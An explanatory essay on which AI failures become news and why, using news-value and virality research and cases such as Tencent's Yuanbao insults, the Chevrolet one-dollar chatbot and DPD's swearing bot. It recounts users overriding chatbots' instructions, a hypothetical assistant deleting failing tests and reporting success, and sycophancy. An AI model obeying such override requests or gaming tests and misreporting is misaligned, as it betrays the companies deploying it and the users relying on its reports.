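# What makes an AI failure newsworthy, and which failures stay out of the news

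## What does it take for an AI failure to become news?

An AI failure is an output or action of an AI system that its developer, its user or the people affected had good reason not to want, such as a wrong answer, an abusive reply or a biased decision. Journalists report a small fraction of these failures, and the amount of harm is only one factor in which ones they cover. Since the 1960s, journalism scholars have studied how events become news. They worked on newspapers and foreign crises, but some of their findings also apply to chatbots.

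### The Yuanbao case

A minor episode from January 2026 shows how an AI failure becomes news. Yuanbao is a chatbot that the Chinese company Tencent launched in May 2024 and later built into WeChat, China's dominant app. Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026) reports that a user with the handle Jianghan asked it for help with website code after an emoji feature stopped responding to double-clicks. Some of the replies called the request "stupid" and told the user to "get lost". In the fuller translation in Li's *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (2026), one reply added that "you simply waste other people's time every day".

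On Friday 2 January, Jianghan posted screenshots and a screen recording on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Jianghan said that the prompts contained nothing prohibited or sensitive and that the abuse had come twice within two hours. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) gives the clearest chronology of what followed. Tencent replied in the comments under the post on Saturday. It apologised, blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output" and said its logs showed no sign that a person had typed the replies. Other outlets reported the story over the weekend. The original post was gone by Monday morning, but the screenshots and video remained online, and Business Insider still saw copies on RedNote on Tuesday.

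Zhitongcaijing (2026) reported that Yuanbao's chatty replies on social platforms had already led people to suspect in December 2025 that staff were writing them, which explains the remark about a human typist. Tencent's denial in January defended the company, but it also confirmed that the words came from the model and that the user had not provoked them, the two things a cautious reporter would have wanted to check. Most outlets could then report a confirmed failure and an apology in the same article.

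Chatbot failures had become news this way long before. In 2017, two bots on a Tencent chat app, XiaoBing and BabyQ, gave politically awkward answers. When asked whether it loved the Communist Party, BabyQ said no. Newspapers worked from screen grabs on another site, and the bots disappeared from the app (Fortune, 2017).

Yuanbao was in the news again within two months. On Chinese New Year's Eve, a man in Xi'an asked it for a festive image, revised his prompt several times, and received a picture with an obscenity instead of a blessing. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) reported the image and Tencent's second apology, and mentioned the January episode.

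### Failure, incident, scandal

The abusive replies were a failure as soon as they appeared on Jianghan's screen, but they became an incident only later. An incident is a recorded event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, so it needs a witness to report it and someone to record it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of such events. Its entry, *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026), counts the exchange as an incident because a malfunction directly caused a person psychological harm. (The monitor labels that reasoning as AI-generated.) *Incident 1382*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that draws mostly on news reports, files the exchange under toxic content based on one press article. Neither entry would exist if Jianghan had simply closed the window,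 although the failure would have been the same.

A scandal is a failure that draws wide public condemnation and forces a named organisation to respond. Yuanbao's January replies, which were embarrassing and a little comic, only half meet this definition. Tencent responded within about a day, but condemnation is harder to find. The Star describes online debate about AI risks and speculation about whether a human wrote the replies, and Li mentions commenters who said they were polite to chatbots.

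Business Insider described the double-click bug but did not report whether Yuanbao ever fixed it. For somebody with a broken website, a chatbot's failure to fix the code may well be more damaging than the failure that made the news, and it is surely more common.

### What journalists select

News values are the criteria by which journalists select events as news. The standard list goes back to Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, who worked at the Peace Research Institute in Oslo. They compared the world to a great number of radio stations all broadcasting at once, and asked which signals would make a listener stop turning the dial. Their answer was a set of twelve factors. An event has better chances if it

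- unfolds at the rhythm of the medium (frequency) and is intense enough to register (threshold);
- allows one clear reading (unambiguity) and means something in the audience's culture (meaningfulness);
- fits what people expect (consonance), yet is rare or surprising within those limits (unexpectedness);
- continues a story already running (continuity) or helps to balance the page (composition);
- involves elite nations or elite people, turns on the acts of individual persons, or has bad consequences.

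Frequency, meaning how well an event's duration fits the publication schedule, is the least obvious of these factors and matters a good deal for AI. A murder happens between two issues of a daily paper, but Galtung and Ruge observed that the building of a dam goes unnoticed until the inauguration. Similarly, a chatbot can insult someone in seconds, while a slow shift in the advice it gives to millions of people does not happen on any particular day.

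Galtung and Ruge treated each factor as present or absent, which gives every event a score from 0 to 12. Their additivity hypothesis is that events with higher scores are more likely to become news. Their complementarity hypothesis is that an event weak on one factor must be strong on another to become news at all. If the threshold were six, an event could reach it in 924 different ways, and they thought this variety helps to hide the factors from the public.

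Galtung and Ruge called additivity "almost too simple to mention" and did not test it, as Bednarek and Caple (2017) point out in *Delving into the Discourse*. Galtung and Ruge did test complementarity, using 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers on the Congo and Cuba crises of 1960 and the Cyprus crisis of 1964. They predicted, for example, that the lower a person's rank, the more negative an event would have to be to make the news. This held for six of nine national groups.

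In *What Is News?* (2001), Harcup and O'Neill, two journalists turned academics, tested the twelve factors on everyday news. They read 1,276 page-lead stories published in March 1999 in three British papers, the *Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Telegraph*. Unambiguity was the most common factor, appearing in 589 stories. They distrusted that result because reporters learn to write clear openings about unclear events, so the clarity may have come from the writer. Threshold, the factor closest to size, appeared in only 173. They proposed their own list of ten news values, including entertainment, which the older list lacked.

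Social media prompted Harcup and O'Neill (2016) to test the list of ten again. In *What is news?*, they applied it to 711 page leads from ten British newspapers in November 2014. Both researchers coded every story and settled their disagreements by discussion. They then coded the 25 stories from British news outlets that people had shared most in 2014, ten on Facebook and fifteen on Twitter.

| News value | 711 newspaper page leads | 25 most-shared stories |
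|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 442 (62%) | 14 (56%) |
| Surprise | 345 (49%) | 16 (64%) |
| Entertainment | 332 (47%) | 17 (68%) |
| Power elite | 216 (30%) | 3 (12%) |
| Magnitude | 165 (23%) | 7 (28%) |

A story can count under several headings. Magnitude, meaning large numbers of people or a large potential impact, ranks well below bad news and surprise in both columns.

The revised list has fifteen values, and a story must generally satisfy "one and preferably more" of them. Two of the additions matter especially for screenshots. "Audio-visuals" means arresting pictures, video or sound. Shareability is the likelihood that people will pass a story on through social media, and Harcup and O'Neill borrowed a rough description from Janine Gibson, a former editor of the *Guardian* website: "stuff that makes you laugh and stuff that makes you angry". These two values have less support than those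 in the table. Neither was on the coding sheet, so neither was counted. The argument for audio-visuals relies on examples such as the year's most popular Facebook story, a set of pictures of a frozen lighthouse in Michigan. The argument for shareability is close to circular, because it starts from stories that people had already shared widely. Harcup and O'Neill call this part of their work tentative.

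### The stories nobody printed

All these lists describe published news. Harcup and O'Neill conceded in 2001 that no content analysis can show which items journalists rejected or never noticed. The difficulty is easy to state in probabilities. A count of printed stories gives the share of news that has some property. A theory of selection needs the reverse, the share of events with that property that become news:

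P(news | property) = P(property | news) × P(news) / P(property)

The last term is how common the property is among all events, reported or not, which we cannot measure from newspapers. If 62% of everything that reached British news desks in November 2014 was bad news, being bad did not make a story more likely to be printed.

Selective coverage also makes it hard to tell whether newsworthy features complement each other. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all AI failures involve a striking quotation and half involve a named victim, that the two are unrelated, and that reporters cover any failure with at least one of them. Out of four typical failures, one has both, one has only the quotation, one has only the victim and one has neither. The press covers the first three. Among those, every failure without a quotation has a named victim, but only half of those with a quotation do. Anyone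 reading the coverage would conclude that quotations and victims substitute for each other, but the pattern appears only because the fourth failure went unreported.

Galtung and Ruge admitted that they had no baseline of "what really happened". *Journal of Peace Research*, which had published their paper, later ran a harsher critique, *International News*, which argued that most tests of additivity and complementarity neglect data from outside the media, and that the theory as a whole may be difficult or impossible to disprove.

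The news values may also explain more about how journalists treat a story than about why they chose it. Galtung and Ruge expected both effects, with each person who handles a chosen item playing up whatever made it newsworthy. The Yuanbao reports may contain an example. The Star, Li and Business Insider all describe a single user, but TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026), a short item based on a Chinese report, describes "multiple users" sharing screenshots and recordings. There may have been several users, or one may have become several as the story was retold.

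### Four properties

For AI failures the long lists suggest a shorter and more specific hypothesis, that four properties make the difference.

A *quotable output* is a phrase or image from the system that is striking on its own and that reporters can repeat in a headline. A *self-contained excerpt* is a piece of output that fits in one screenshot and is understandable without its context. The two often occur together, but a wrong sum fits in a screenshot without being striking, and a startling sentence may make sense only after forty earlier messages. *Attribution* means publicly linking a failure to a particular model or company. An *identifiable victim* is a harmed person whom a reporter can name and describe, as opposed to a number of unnamed people. Sympathy for that person presumably helps the failure become news.

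| Property | News values it serves, from the 2016 list | Factors from the 1965 list | Yuanbao, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotable output | Surprise, bad news, conflict, entertainment | Unexpectedness, negative consequences | "Get lost" |
| Self-contained excerpt | Audio-visuals, shareability | Frequency, unambiguity | Screenshots and a recording |
| Attribution | Power elite (which includes corporations), follow-up | Unambiguity, continuity | Tencent confirmed it within about a day |
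| Identifiable victim | Drama, bad news | Reference to persons | A handle, and hurt feelings |

None of the four properties in the table increases with the number of people harmed, and one of them, an identifiable victim, favours single cases. If the hypothesis is right, the number of people affected won't make a slight harm to a million people newsworthy unless something else about it interests reporters.

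The Yuanbao case had the first three properties in full and the fourth hardly at all, so coverage does not require a sympathetic, named victim. The case supports few other conclusions, because the story had other advantages. Yuanbao was easy to compare to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The story was also topical, because on 27 December China's internet regulator had published draft rules for human-like AI services that, as Li noted, would require providers to keep their models from insulting people. The Star also wrote that there had been no earlier reports of insulting replies from Yuanbao, which made this one a novelty. But tens of millions of people use the assistant every day, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that there had been no earlier insults.

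If additivity holds for AI failures, a failure with more of the four properties is more likely to become news than one with fewer. To test this, researchers need data on failures that didn't make the news as well as those that did, or experiments on sharing that change one property and hold the rest fixed.

### Which failures bear on alignment

How newsworthy an AI failure is and how much it matters for AI safety are separate questions. A failure is alignment-relevant if it shows a system pursuing or favouring something other than what it should, rather than an outage or a lack of ability. Suppose a programmer tells a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, and the assistant deletes the failing tests and reports success. This is alignment-relevant because the assistant tried to make the program appear to work instead of making it work. If the assistant had made an honest attempt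 to fix the program and failed, the failure would be one of ability.

Yuanbao's insults are a borderline case. Li reports that an industry analyst guessed the model had picked up abusive language from notes that human programmers had left in its training data. If so, the model reproduced a kind of text it should have avoided, which loosely fits the definition. Two outbursts within two hours, and another in February, make a lone accident less likely. How much weight to give them depends on how often Yuanbao produces abuse and after what kinds of prompts. Tencent's apology gave no figure, only the phrase "low-probability".

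## Why do quotable outputs and screenshots travel so far?

Most people who saw Jianghan's screenshots had never asked Yuanbao to fix a website and were not harmed by the insults. They looked anyway, and some kept sharing the pictures after the original post was gone. A common explanation is that such material is vivid. By the usual definition, from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, vivid information is concrete, emotionally interesting, and close to the reader in time, place or the senses. "Get lost" fits this definition, unlike an error rate.

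Vividness could attract people's attention, make them share, or change what they believe. Researchers measure these effects separately, with clicks, shares and questionnaires, and get quite different results, though commentators tend to treat the three as one.

### Vivid messages persuade less than people expect

In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory experiments on vividness and persuasion and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes that conclusion, then revisits the question with a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. It covers 43 experiments that randomly gave people either a vivid or a plain version of a message. The vivid version might have a photograph instead of a scientific diagram, or one patient's story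 instead of statistics. The experimenters then measured people's attitudes or what they intended to do.

On average, vividness moved attitudes by d = 0.31 and intentions by d = 0.39. Here d is the difference between the average scores of the vivid and plain groups, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.31 means that a random reader of the vivid version is more favourable than a random reader of the plain one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect. When Blondé and Girandola removed the outliers, the figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22, or about 55% and 56%.

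Even these figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, which tends to push the pooled figure up. Their plots of effect size against study size were also lopsided, as they would be if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. A formal test for this bias fell just short of significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions), and they judged the bias unlikely. They also found that vividness changed attitudes more for positive topics, such as a product for sale, than for negative ones, which would include a chatbot's failure.

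Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments that may explain why people still believe vivid messages are more persuasive. Participants rated the vivid message as more persuasive, but it changed their own attitudes no more than the less vivid one did. Company managers could easily make the same mistake about an embarrassing screenshot and overestimate how many customers it has put off. The experiments did not involve managers, so this is conjecture, but it would help explain why companies react so quickly to outputs that have done little harm.

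### What makes people click

Better evidence on attention comes from Upworthy, an American website launched in 2012 that became famous for clickbait. Its editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story. They showed the most promising few to different visitors at random and counted the clicks. All the headlines in a test led to the same article, so any difference in clicks beyond chance had to come from the wording.

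Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines that Upworthy had shown more than 205 million times. They registered their hypotheses before they had the data. In a headline of average length, about fifteen words, each extra negative word (most often "wrong", "bad" or "awful") raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These percentages are relative. The average headline drew 139 clicks per 10,000 times it was shown, so one more negative word would bring that to about 142.

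Two checks have supported the finding. Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy data, reported that 22% of the tests were probably not properly randomized. Between June 2013 and January 2014, a server seems to have shown every visitor the same headline for a while before switching to the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, had two language models judge the meaning of each headline instead of counting words from a list, as Robertson and colleagues had done. They still found the effect of negativity, but positive headlines no longer lost clicks.

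Wording that appeals to group loyalties seems to add to the effect. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* analyzed 43,932 Upworthy headlines and found that those with both negative language and language about group identity had a 9.9% higher click rate. This modest gain is far too small to explain why one chatbot reply reaches millions of people when most are seen by only one person.

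### What makes people share

In the best-known study of sharing, *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2011), Berger and Milkman collected all 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page between 30 August and 30 November 2008. One in five made the newspaper's list of most e-mailed articles. Software counted the positive and negative words in every article, and human raters scored a random sample of 2,566 articles for qualities such as anger, awe, anxiety, sadness and surprise. Berger and Milkman estimated how much each quality changed an article's chance of making the list, controlling for the other qualities, the author's fame and the hours the article had spent in prominent positions.

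Anger had one of the largest effects. An article one standard deviation more infuriating than average had about a 27% chance of making the list, compared with a base rate of 20%, a relative rise of 34%. This follows from anger's coefficient of 0.38 in the statistical model, which multiplies the odds by e^0.38, or about 1.46, raising them from 0.25 to 0.366. (Berger and Milkman call the 34% a rise in the odds in their text, but their chart labels it as probability, which fits the arithmetic.) Awe and practical usefulness each produced a relative rise of 30%, and surprise produced one of 14%.

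Articles that make people angry differ from other articles in many ways, so Berger and Milkman also ran experiments. They gave 49 people a story about an advertising campaign for pork sausages, in which the company's new spokesman was either a farmer or a rabbi. On a seven-point scale, willingness to share averaged 2.92 for the farmer and 3.97 for the rabbi. Another 45 people read about an airline whose baggage handlers had damaged a band's guitars. Willingness to share averaged 5.71 when the handlers seemed not to care and the airline refused to pay, and 3.37 for a milder version. Stories about chatbots often resemble one of these two, with a company that has picked an absurdly unsuitable representative or treated a customer badly. The samples were small, though, and the participants only said what they would share.

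Berger and Milkman argue that anger, anxiety, awe and amusement arouse people physiologically, which makes them more likely to share, while sadness does the opposite. This explanation looks shaky. Berger had reported in an earlier experiment with 40 students that physically aroused people were more likely to e-mail an article, whatever had aroused them. *Does physiological arousal increase social transmission of information?* describes two larger replications, with 111 and 160 participants, and neither found the effect. Anger could still increase sharing for some other reason. In *The impact of content sentiment and emotionality on content virality*, Heimbach and Hinz (2016) repeated the newspaper study with a leading German news magazine. They could not reproduce every effect but judged their results consistent with the original. They also found that positivity increased sharing only up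 to a point, then reduced it.

Sharing and clicking seem to respond to different emotions. The table gives the change for a rise of one standard deviation in each quality.

| Quality | Clicks on a headline (Robertson and colleagues) | Chance of making the most e-mailed list (Berger and Milkman) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | no clear effect | +34% |
| Fear or anxiety | −0.7% | +21% |
| Sadness | +0.7% | −16% |
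| Positive wording | −0.8% | +13% |

Only the signs of the effects are comparable, because one column concerns words in headlines and the other concerns whole articles. The signs differ in every row where both studies found an effect. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this is because people click in private on whatever they want to see, but when they share something in public or with an acquaintance, they consider how the choice will make them look.

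Differences in audience may also explain why studies disagree about whether people prefer to share positive or negative news. The readers Berger and Milkman studied preferred to pass on positive articles, mostly by e-mail to friends and relatives. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) covers 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites and about 579 million posts, and finds that Facebook and Twitter users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to negative articles. The preference was stronger for political articles about the opposing side. Moral language also increases sharing on social media. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion* (2025), Brady, Rathje and colleagues pooled 27 studies and found that each additional word expressing both emotion and a moral judgement made a message 12% more likely to be shared. Moral words in Upworthy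 headlines, by contrast, reduced clicks.

### Shareworthy and newsworthy

Communication researchers call the qualities that make people pass a story on "shareworthiness", by analogy with newsworthiness. Surprise and bad news help with both, but editors and people who share posts choose stories for different reasons. An editor has pages to fill for a general readership and some obligation to cover ministers, courts and budgets. Someone who shares a post wants a reaction from people they know and has no such obligation. This fits Harcup and O'Neill's finding that the powerful appeared much less often in the most-shared stories than in newspaper page leads.

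People had a taste for shareable material long before online platforms existed. *Psychology of virality* notes that witch-hunting manuals were among the bestselling books in the years after the printing press was invented. Reporters used to find a story before readers passed it on, but that order has changed for AI failures. With Yuanbao and both of the cases below, the public shared the material first, and reporters then wrote about the sharing as part of the story. A failure that nobody wants to share may therefore never reach an editor.

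People can also read a self-contained screenshot in full while scrolling, without clicking anything. With a news link, they have to click before they can read the story and decide whether to share it, and Upworthy's average headline got a click about once in every 70 times it was shown. The findings on clicks therefore apply mainly to news articles about a screenshot, and the findings on sharing apply to the screenshot itself.

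Small differences in sharing can also have large effects, because they compound. Suppose that each person who sees a post brings it, on average, to R further people. If R is below 1, the post eventually dies out, and the total audience for each initial viewer is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

With R = 0.8, that comes to 5 people. If one more indignant word makes everyone 12% more likely to share, R rises to 0.896 and the audience to 9.6, nearly double. Real networks are less regular, and a single account with a million followers can matter more than any chain of friends. Still, this effect may help explain why two similarly serious failures can reach audiences of very different sizes.

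### Why chatbot text suits sharing

Chatbot output is already text, so a reporter can quote the failure instead of describing it. A reporter writing about a faulty brake has to describe the fault, find a photograph and perhaps explain some engineering. When a chatbot insults a customer, the reporter can put the insult in the headline and use a screenshot of it as both illustration and evidence.

The output is also usually in the first person and addressed to somebody. Readers take "you simply waste other people's time" as a remark, which seems to come from a speaker with an attitude. This gives a software fault some of the appeal of a story about a person, a kind of story long considered newsworthy. According to Matias, a team that compared 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines found that "I" and "me" raised the click rate while "we" and "us" lowered it. The "I" in those headlines was generally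 a human being, however, so the finding may not apply to machines.

Lay readers can judge many chatbot failures immediately, but they can rarely judge a bad score or ranking that way. Imagine a hiring system that ranks a qualified applicant 212th out of 300 because it penalizes career gaps. A screenshot of that rank wouldn't show that anything was wrong. To see the failure, someone would need the other 299 applications and the job requirements, and would then have to compare applicants who had gaps with similar applicants who had none. The applicant would probably receive only a rejection and never see the ranking.

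The failures best suited to sharing break a rule that every reader knows, such as that a company's assistant should be polite, should not swear and should not criticize the company. A chatbot's recommendation of the wrong drug dose, or its code with a security hole, also fits in a screenshot, but only a specialist can see the error. To everyone else, the output might even look impressive.

Chat windows usually carry a logo, so readers know which company to criticize and reporters know whose press office to call. The logo can also make the output funnier. A rude poem about a delivery company is mildly amusing when an anonymous program writes it, but much funnier when the company's own program does, because that program is supposed to represent the company.

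Finally, anyone with access to the chatbot can try the same prompt, and each time the failure recurs, it produces a new screenshot and another reason to talk about the first. Reporters can also easily repeat the prompt to check for fakery, though the check is imperfect. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a real failure may not recur, and the company can alter the system or switch it off within hours. Outsiders cannot test a faulty ranking this way because they cannot resubmit three hundred applications.

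The headline and newspaper studies did not examine chatbot output, so the argument that these features help it spread relies on analogy and examples. The next two examples are famous because they spread, so they can show how the features worked but not how often they fail.

### A Chevrolet for one dollar

In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a customer-service chatbot on its website. Fullpath, which sells software to car dealers, had supplied it, and a label in the chat window showed that it ran on ChatGPT. Users found that it would do things unrelated to cars, such as write computer code, and began sharing the results.

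Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, went further by instructing the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said, however ridiculous, and to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then said he wanted a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe and had a maximum budget of one dollar. The chatbot replied, "That's a deal, and that's a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies." Bakke posted the exchange on X, where it drew more than 20 million views.

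The output was highly quotable, although Bakke had dictated the best part of the line himself. Readers could understand the excerpt without further explanation because the instruction, the request and the reply were short enough to show together. The window showed the dealer's name and ChatGPT's, and most readers would have recognised Chevrolet as well. Only the dealer stood to lose anything, and readers were unlikely to feel sorry for a local car dealer.

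The incident caused almost no material harm. Bakke did not get the car, which sold for more than $50,000, and did not seriously try to. A court would probably not have found a contract, because he had scripted the chatbot's acceptance as a joke. Still, the dealer took the chatbot down, and General Motors, which makes Chevrolets, issued a statement in which it mentioned the importance of human intelligence when using AI-generated content. Fullpath's chief executive said the chatbot had resisted many other attempts to make it misbehave. Those refusals did not circulate, probably because people had little reason to share screenshots of them.

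### DPD's chatbot and its poem

A month later, on 18 January 2024, the musician Ashley Beauchamp was trying to trace a missing parcel through the online chat of the delivery company DPD in Britain. The chatbot could not tell him where the parcel was or give him a phone number for someone who might know. Frustrated, he began to play with it. He asked for a poem about a useless chatbot, and it wrote one about a chatbot named DPD that was "useless at providing help". He told it to disregard its rules and swear, and it did. When he asked it to recommend better delivery firms and to exaggerate, it called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world.

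Beauchamp posted screenshots on X. One post reached about 800,000 views within a day, and news organisations in several countries covered the story. DPD said that the AI part of its chat had worked successfully for years, that an error had occurred after a system update, and that it had immediately disabled the AI.

This case had all four properties. The poem and the swearing were quotable, the screenshots needed little explanation, and the chatbot named DPD in the poem. Beauchamp was also a mildly sympathetic victim, a customer with a lost parcel and a sense of humour, who gave his name and talked to reporters. Yet the Chevrolet post drew many times more views without any victim, so having a sympathetic victim did not decide how far these posts travelled. The comparison is rough because Bakke and Beauchamp started with different followings, and view counts on X measure how often a post appears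 on a screen, not how many people read it.

Like Bakke, the user had asked for the offending output. Both stories still made the news, although Yuanbao's unprompted insults are a more worrying fault. In both customers' chats, the chatbot followed the customer's wishes over those of the company that had installed it, which produced a joke at the company's expense.

The chatbot's swearing and poem injured nobody, and the parcel had gone missing before the chat began. DPD's other customers were harmed by a duller failure, a help service that could neither find a parcel nor transfer them to a person who could. Everyone who had the same problem that day had a similar complaint. If Beauchamp had stopped when the chatbot failed to help, he would have had a screenshot of an unhelpful reply about a delivery, which few people would have shared.

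## What does a viral screenshot prove?

Beauchamp gave his name and DPD admitted the fault, so readers had good reason to believe his screenshots. Many viral screenshots have much less support. To judge what one shows about a chatbot, a reader can ask whether the image is authentic, what came before it in the conversation, whether the user provoked the output, and how often the model produces it. An image can spread widely without answers to any of these questions, because a forged insult is as quotable as a real one and can look the same.

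### Authenticity

In April 2026, posts on LinkedIn and Instagram claimed that McDonald's customer-service bot, supposedly named Grimace, would debug code for anyone who asked. One post advised readers to stop paying for Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, because "McDonald's AI is FREE". Fast Company reported that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof, so the number of posts added nothing to the evidence. A source familiar with the matter told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no sign of the exploit and that the images were probably fraudulent. This is weak evidence too, because the source was anonymous and did not speak for McDonald's. *McDonald's Chatbot* (Pignati, 2026), an article on a security vendor's website, still presented the claim as fact after an update in October.

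A similar story about Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's bot, is harder to settle. In March 2026, Nishant Hooda posted an image on LinkedIn that showed Pepper answering a coding question. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reported the exchange as fact and added that Chipotle had already fixed the problem. The same article lists Hooda's company, Docket, among those that sell tools for testing such bots, so he had a commercial interest. Two weeks later, a Chipotle spokeswoman told the trade publication CIO that the post "was Photoshopped" and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not write code. According to CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), she did not reply when asked what Pepper used instead and why Chipotle thought the image was fake.

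Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* later reported that developers had got Pepper to write code. One of them, Maksim Soltan, worked out how the chat window communicated with Chipotle's servers. Another, Rob Dezendorf, used this to connect Pepper to a popular coding program and released the result as ChipotlAI Max. Chipotle then changed its product to block it. Hooda's image could still be a forgery. But if Gizmodo's account is right, Chipotle was wrong about what its own bot could do, and a company's denial of a viral post deserves about as much caution as the post itself.

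Real and fake images can also circulate together. In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, which are search summaries written by a language model, to all its American users. Within about a week, people were sharing overviews that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a rock a day. In a statement titled *AI Overviews*, Google admitted that "some odd, inaccurate or unhelpful" overviews had appeared, but it also alleged "a very large number of faked screenshots". It said that dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared. Quartz covered this statement, but the same article described as real a viral answer that told a depressed user to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge.

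Google encouraged anyone who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves. But by then it had made more than a dozen changes to the system and removed some overviews, so even an answer the system had actually given might not appear again.

Asking the chatbot is an even worse check. In November 2026, an X user called Lakshya posted screenshots of an exchange in which he repeatedly asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, why KFC has that name. The replies became shorter and more dramatic, until Gemini supposedly threatened to find him once it was autonomous and make him explain KFC a million times. The post had more than 14.7 million views when Business Today asked Gemini about it. Gemini denied that it would write such a thing and called the screenshots a staged meme. Business Today pointed out that this denial proved nothing either way. Anybody looking at the pictures could have given Gemini's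 reasons, such as the creator's watermark and the scripted punchlines. Google had not commented, and nobody had authenticated the conversation.

Some cases have better evidence. In November 2024, Gemini produced a reply that called a graduate student in Michigan "a stain on the universe" and asked him to die. TechRadar's *Did Google's Gemini AI spontaneously threaten a user?* reports that his sister posted the chat log as well as the reply, and that Google acknowledged the output and said it had broken company policy. Independent reproduction is also good evidence. CIO could not confirm the Chipotle image, but it did reproduce similar behavior in Amazon's shopping assistant, which users had prompted to write code and give a recipe for spaghetti bolognese.

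### Context

An authentic screenshot can still mislead by leaving out context. In March 2026, Katie Miller posted screenshots on X in which Claude appeared to say that it would kill her. NDTV's *Elon Musk Responds To Viral Claude AI Chat* (2026) quotes her question as beginning "So I'll ask you again", so she had asked at least once before, but the article does not describe that earlier exchange. The question was also hypothetical. It asked whether Claude would kill her if it could, supposing it wanted a physical body and she stood in the way. Claude replied that it probably would, if it were "truly rational and goal-oriented". She then demanded a yes or no with no explanation, and Claude answered "Yes".

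That last reply is the most quotable part of the exchange, and it leaves out all the earlier conditions. NDTV's summary describes the chatbot as "admitting it would kill to achieve a physical form". Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes a competing chatbot, shared the post with the comment "Troubling". The full exchange might still be troubling as an example of a model reasoning its way to violence inside a hypothetical, which is different from wanting a body.

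Context weakened another Gemini story much more. Screenshots that circulated in November 2026 appeared to show Gemini promising to keep a student's cheating secret and then revealing it to his teacher. Tech Times UK's *Google Gemini Promises to Keep Student's Cheating Secret* (2026) explains that the supposed teacher had joined the same conversation, and that there was no evidence that Gemini had accessed or reported a private one. At worst, Gemini broke its promise in a conversation the student was part of, which is less serious than the privacy breach the screenshots suggested.

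Even a complete transcript may lack some of the context. Many chatbots let users save standing instructions, such as a request to answer rudely or play a character, and these shape every reply without appearing in the chat.

### Provocation

A user can produce a bad output on purpose, as Bakke did with the Chevrolet dealer's bot. Google suspected that some people who tested AI Overviews had done the same, citing nonsensical searches "seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results". *Man asks Gemini why Kentucky Fried Chicken is called KFC* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the user kept pretending not to understand for 15 messages.

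Provocation makes an output less alarming, but how much less depends on how far the user had to depart from ordinary use. Few customers will instruct a car dealer's chatbot to agree with everything they say, but someone with dementia might sincerely ask the same question 15 times. If Gemini really did respond to repetition with threats, innocent users could encounter that fault, even though this user was joking.

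In a TikTok trend of autumn 2026, people told ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app, then posted screenshots of its answer. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) reports that the chatbot wrote personal farewells based on dates, events and shared habits it remembered, and that one repost on X passed 14 million views. The article connects the trend with worries about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The users provoked these answers, but with a single ordinary sentence that someone really leaving might also write. Because many people tried the same prompt, their screenshots together are better evidence of what ChatGPT usually does than one strange conversation would be. The sample is still skewed, because users who got a plain goodbye had little reason to post it.

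### Rate

A genuine screenshot proves that a model can produce the output shown, but gives almost no information about how often it does. Suppose, for illustration, that people have 30 billion exchanges with a chatbot in a month. If it threatens users once in a billion exchanges, it will make about 30 threats that month, compared with about 30 million if it does so once in a thousand. A screenshot could easily turn up at either rate, so a single one is little evidence for one rate over the other.

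A simple model shows how this affects the news:

expected stories = exchanges × failure rate × chance that a failure is posted and picked up

The last factor combines every step required between the failure and the article, from the user noticing the failure to an editor wanting the story. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Failure | Exchanges a month | Failure rate | Failures | Chance of pick-up | Expected stories |
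|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startling insult | 30 billion | 1 in 10 million | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| Dull error | 30 billion | 1 in 50 | 600 million | 0 | 0 |
| Startling insult from a smaller rival | 300 million | 1 in 1 million | 300 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 |

The dull error is 200,000 times as common as the insult, but it never makes the news because nobody would post it. The smaller rival insults users at ten times the big chatbot's rate, but it has a hundredth of the traffic, so it produces a tenth as many insults and gets a tenth of the coverage. Someone who judged the two products by their headlines would wrongly conclude that the big chatbot is more likely to insult a user.

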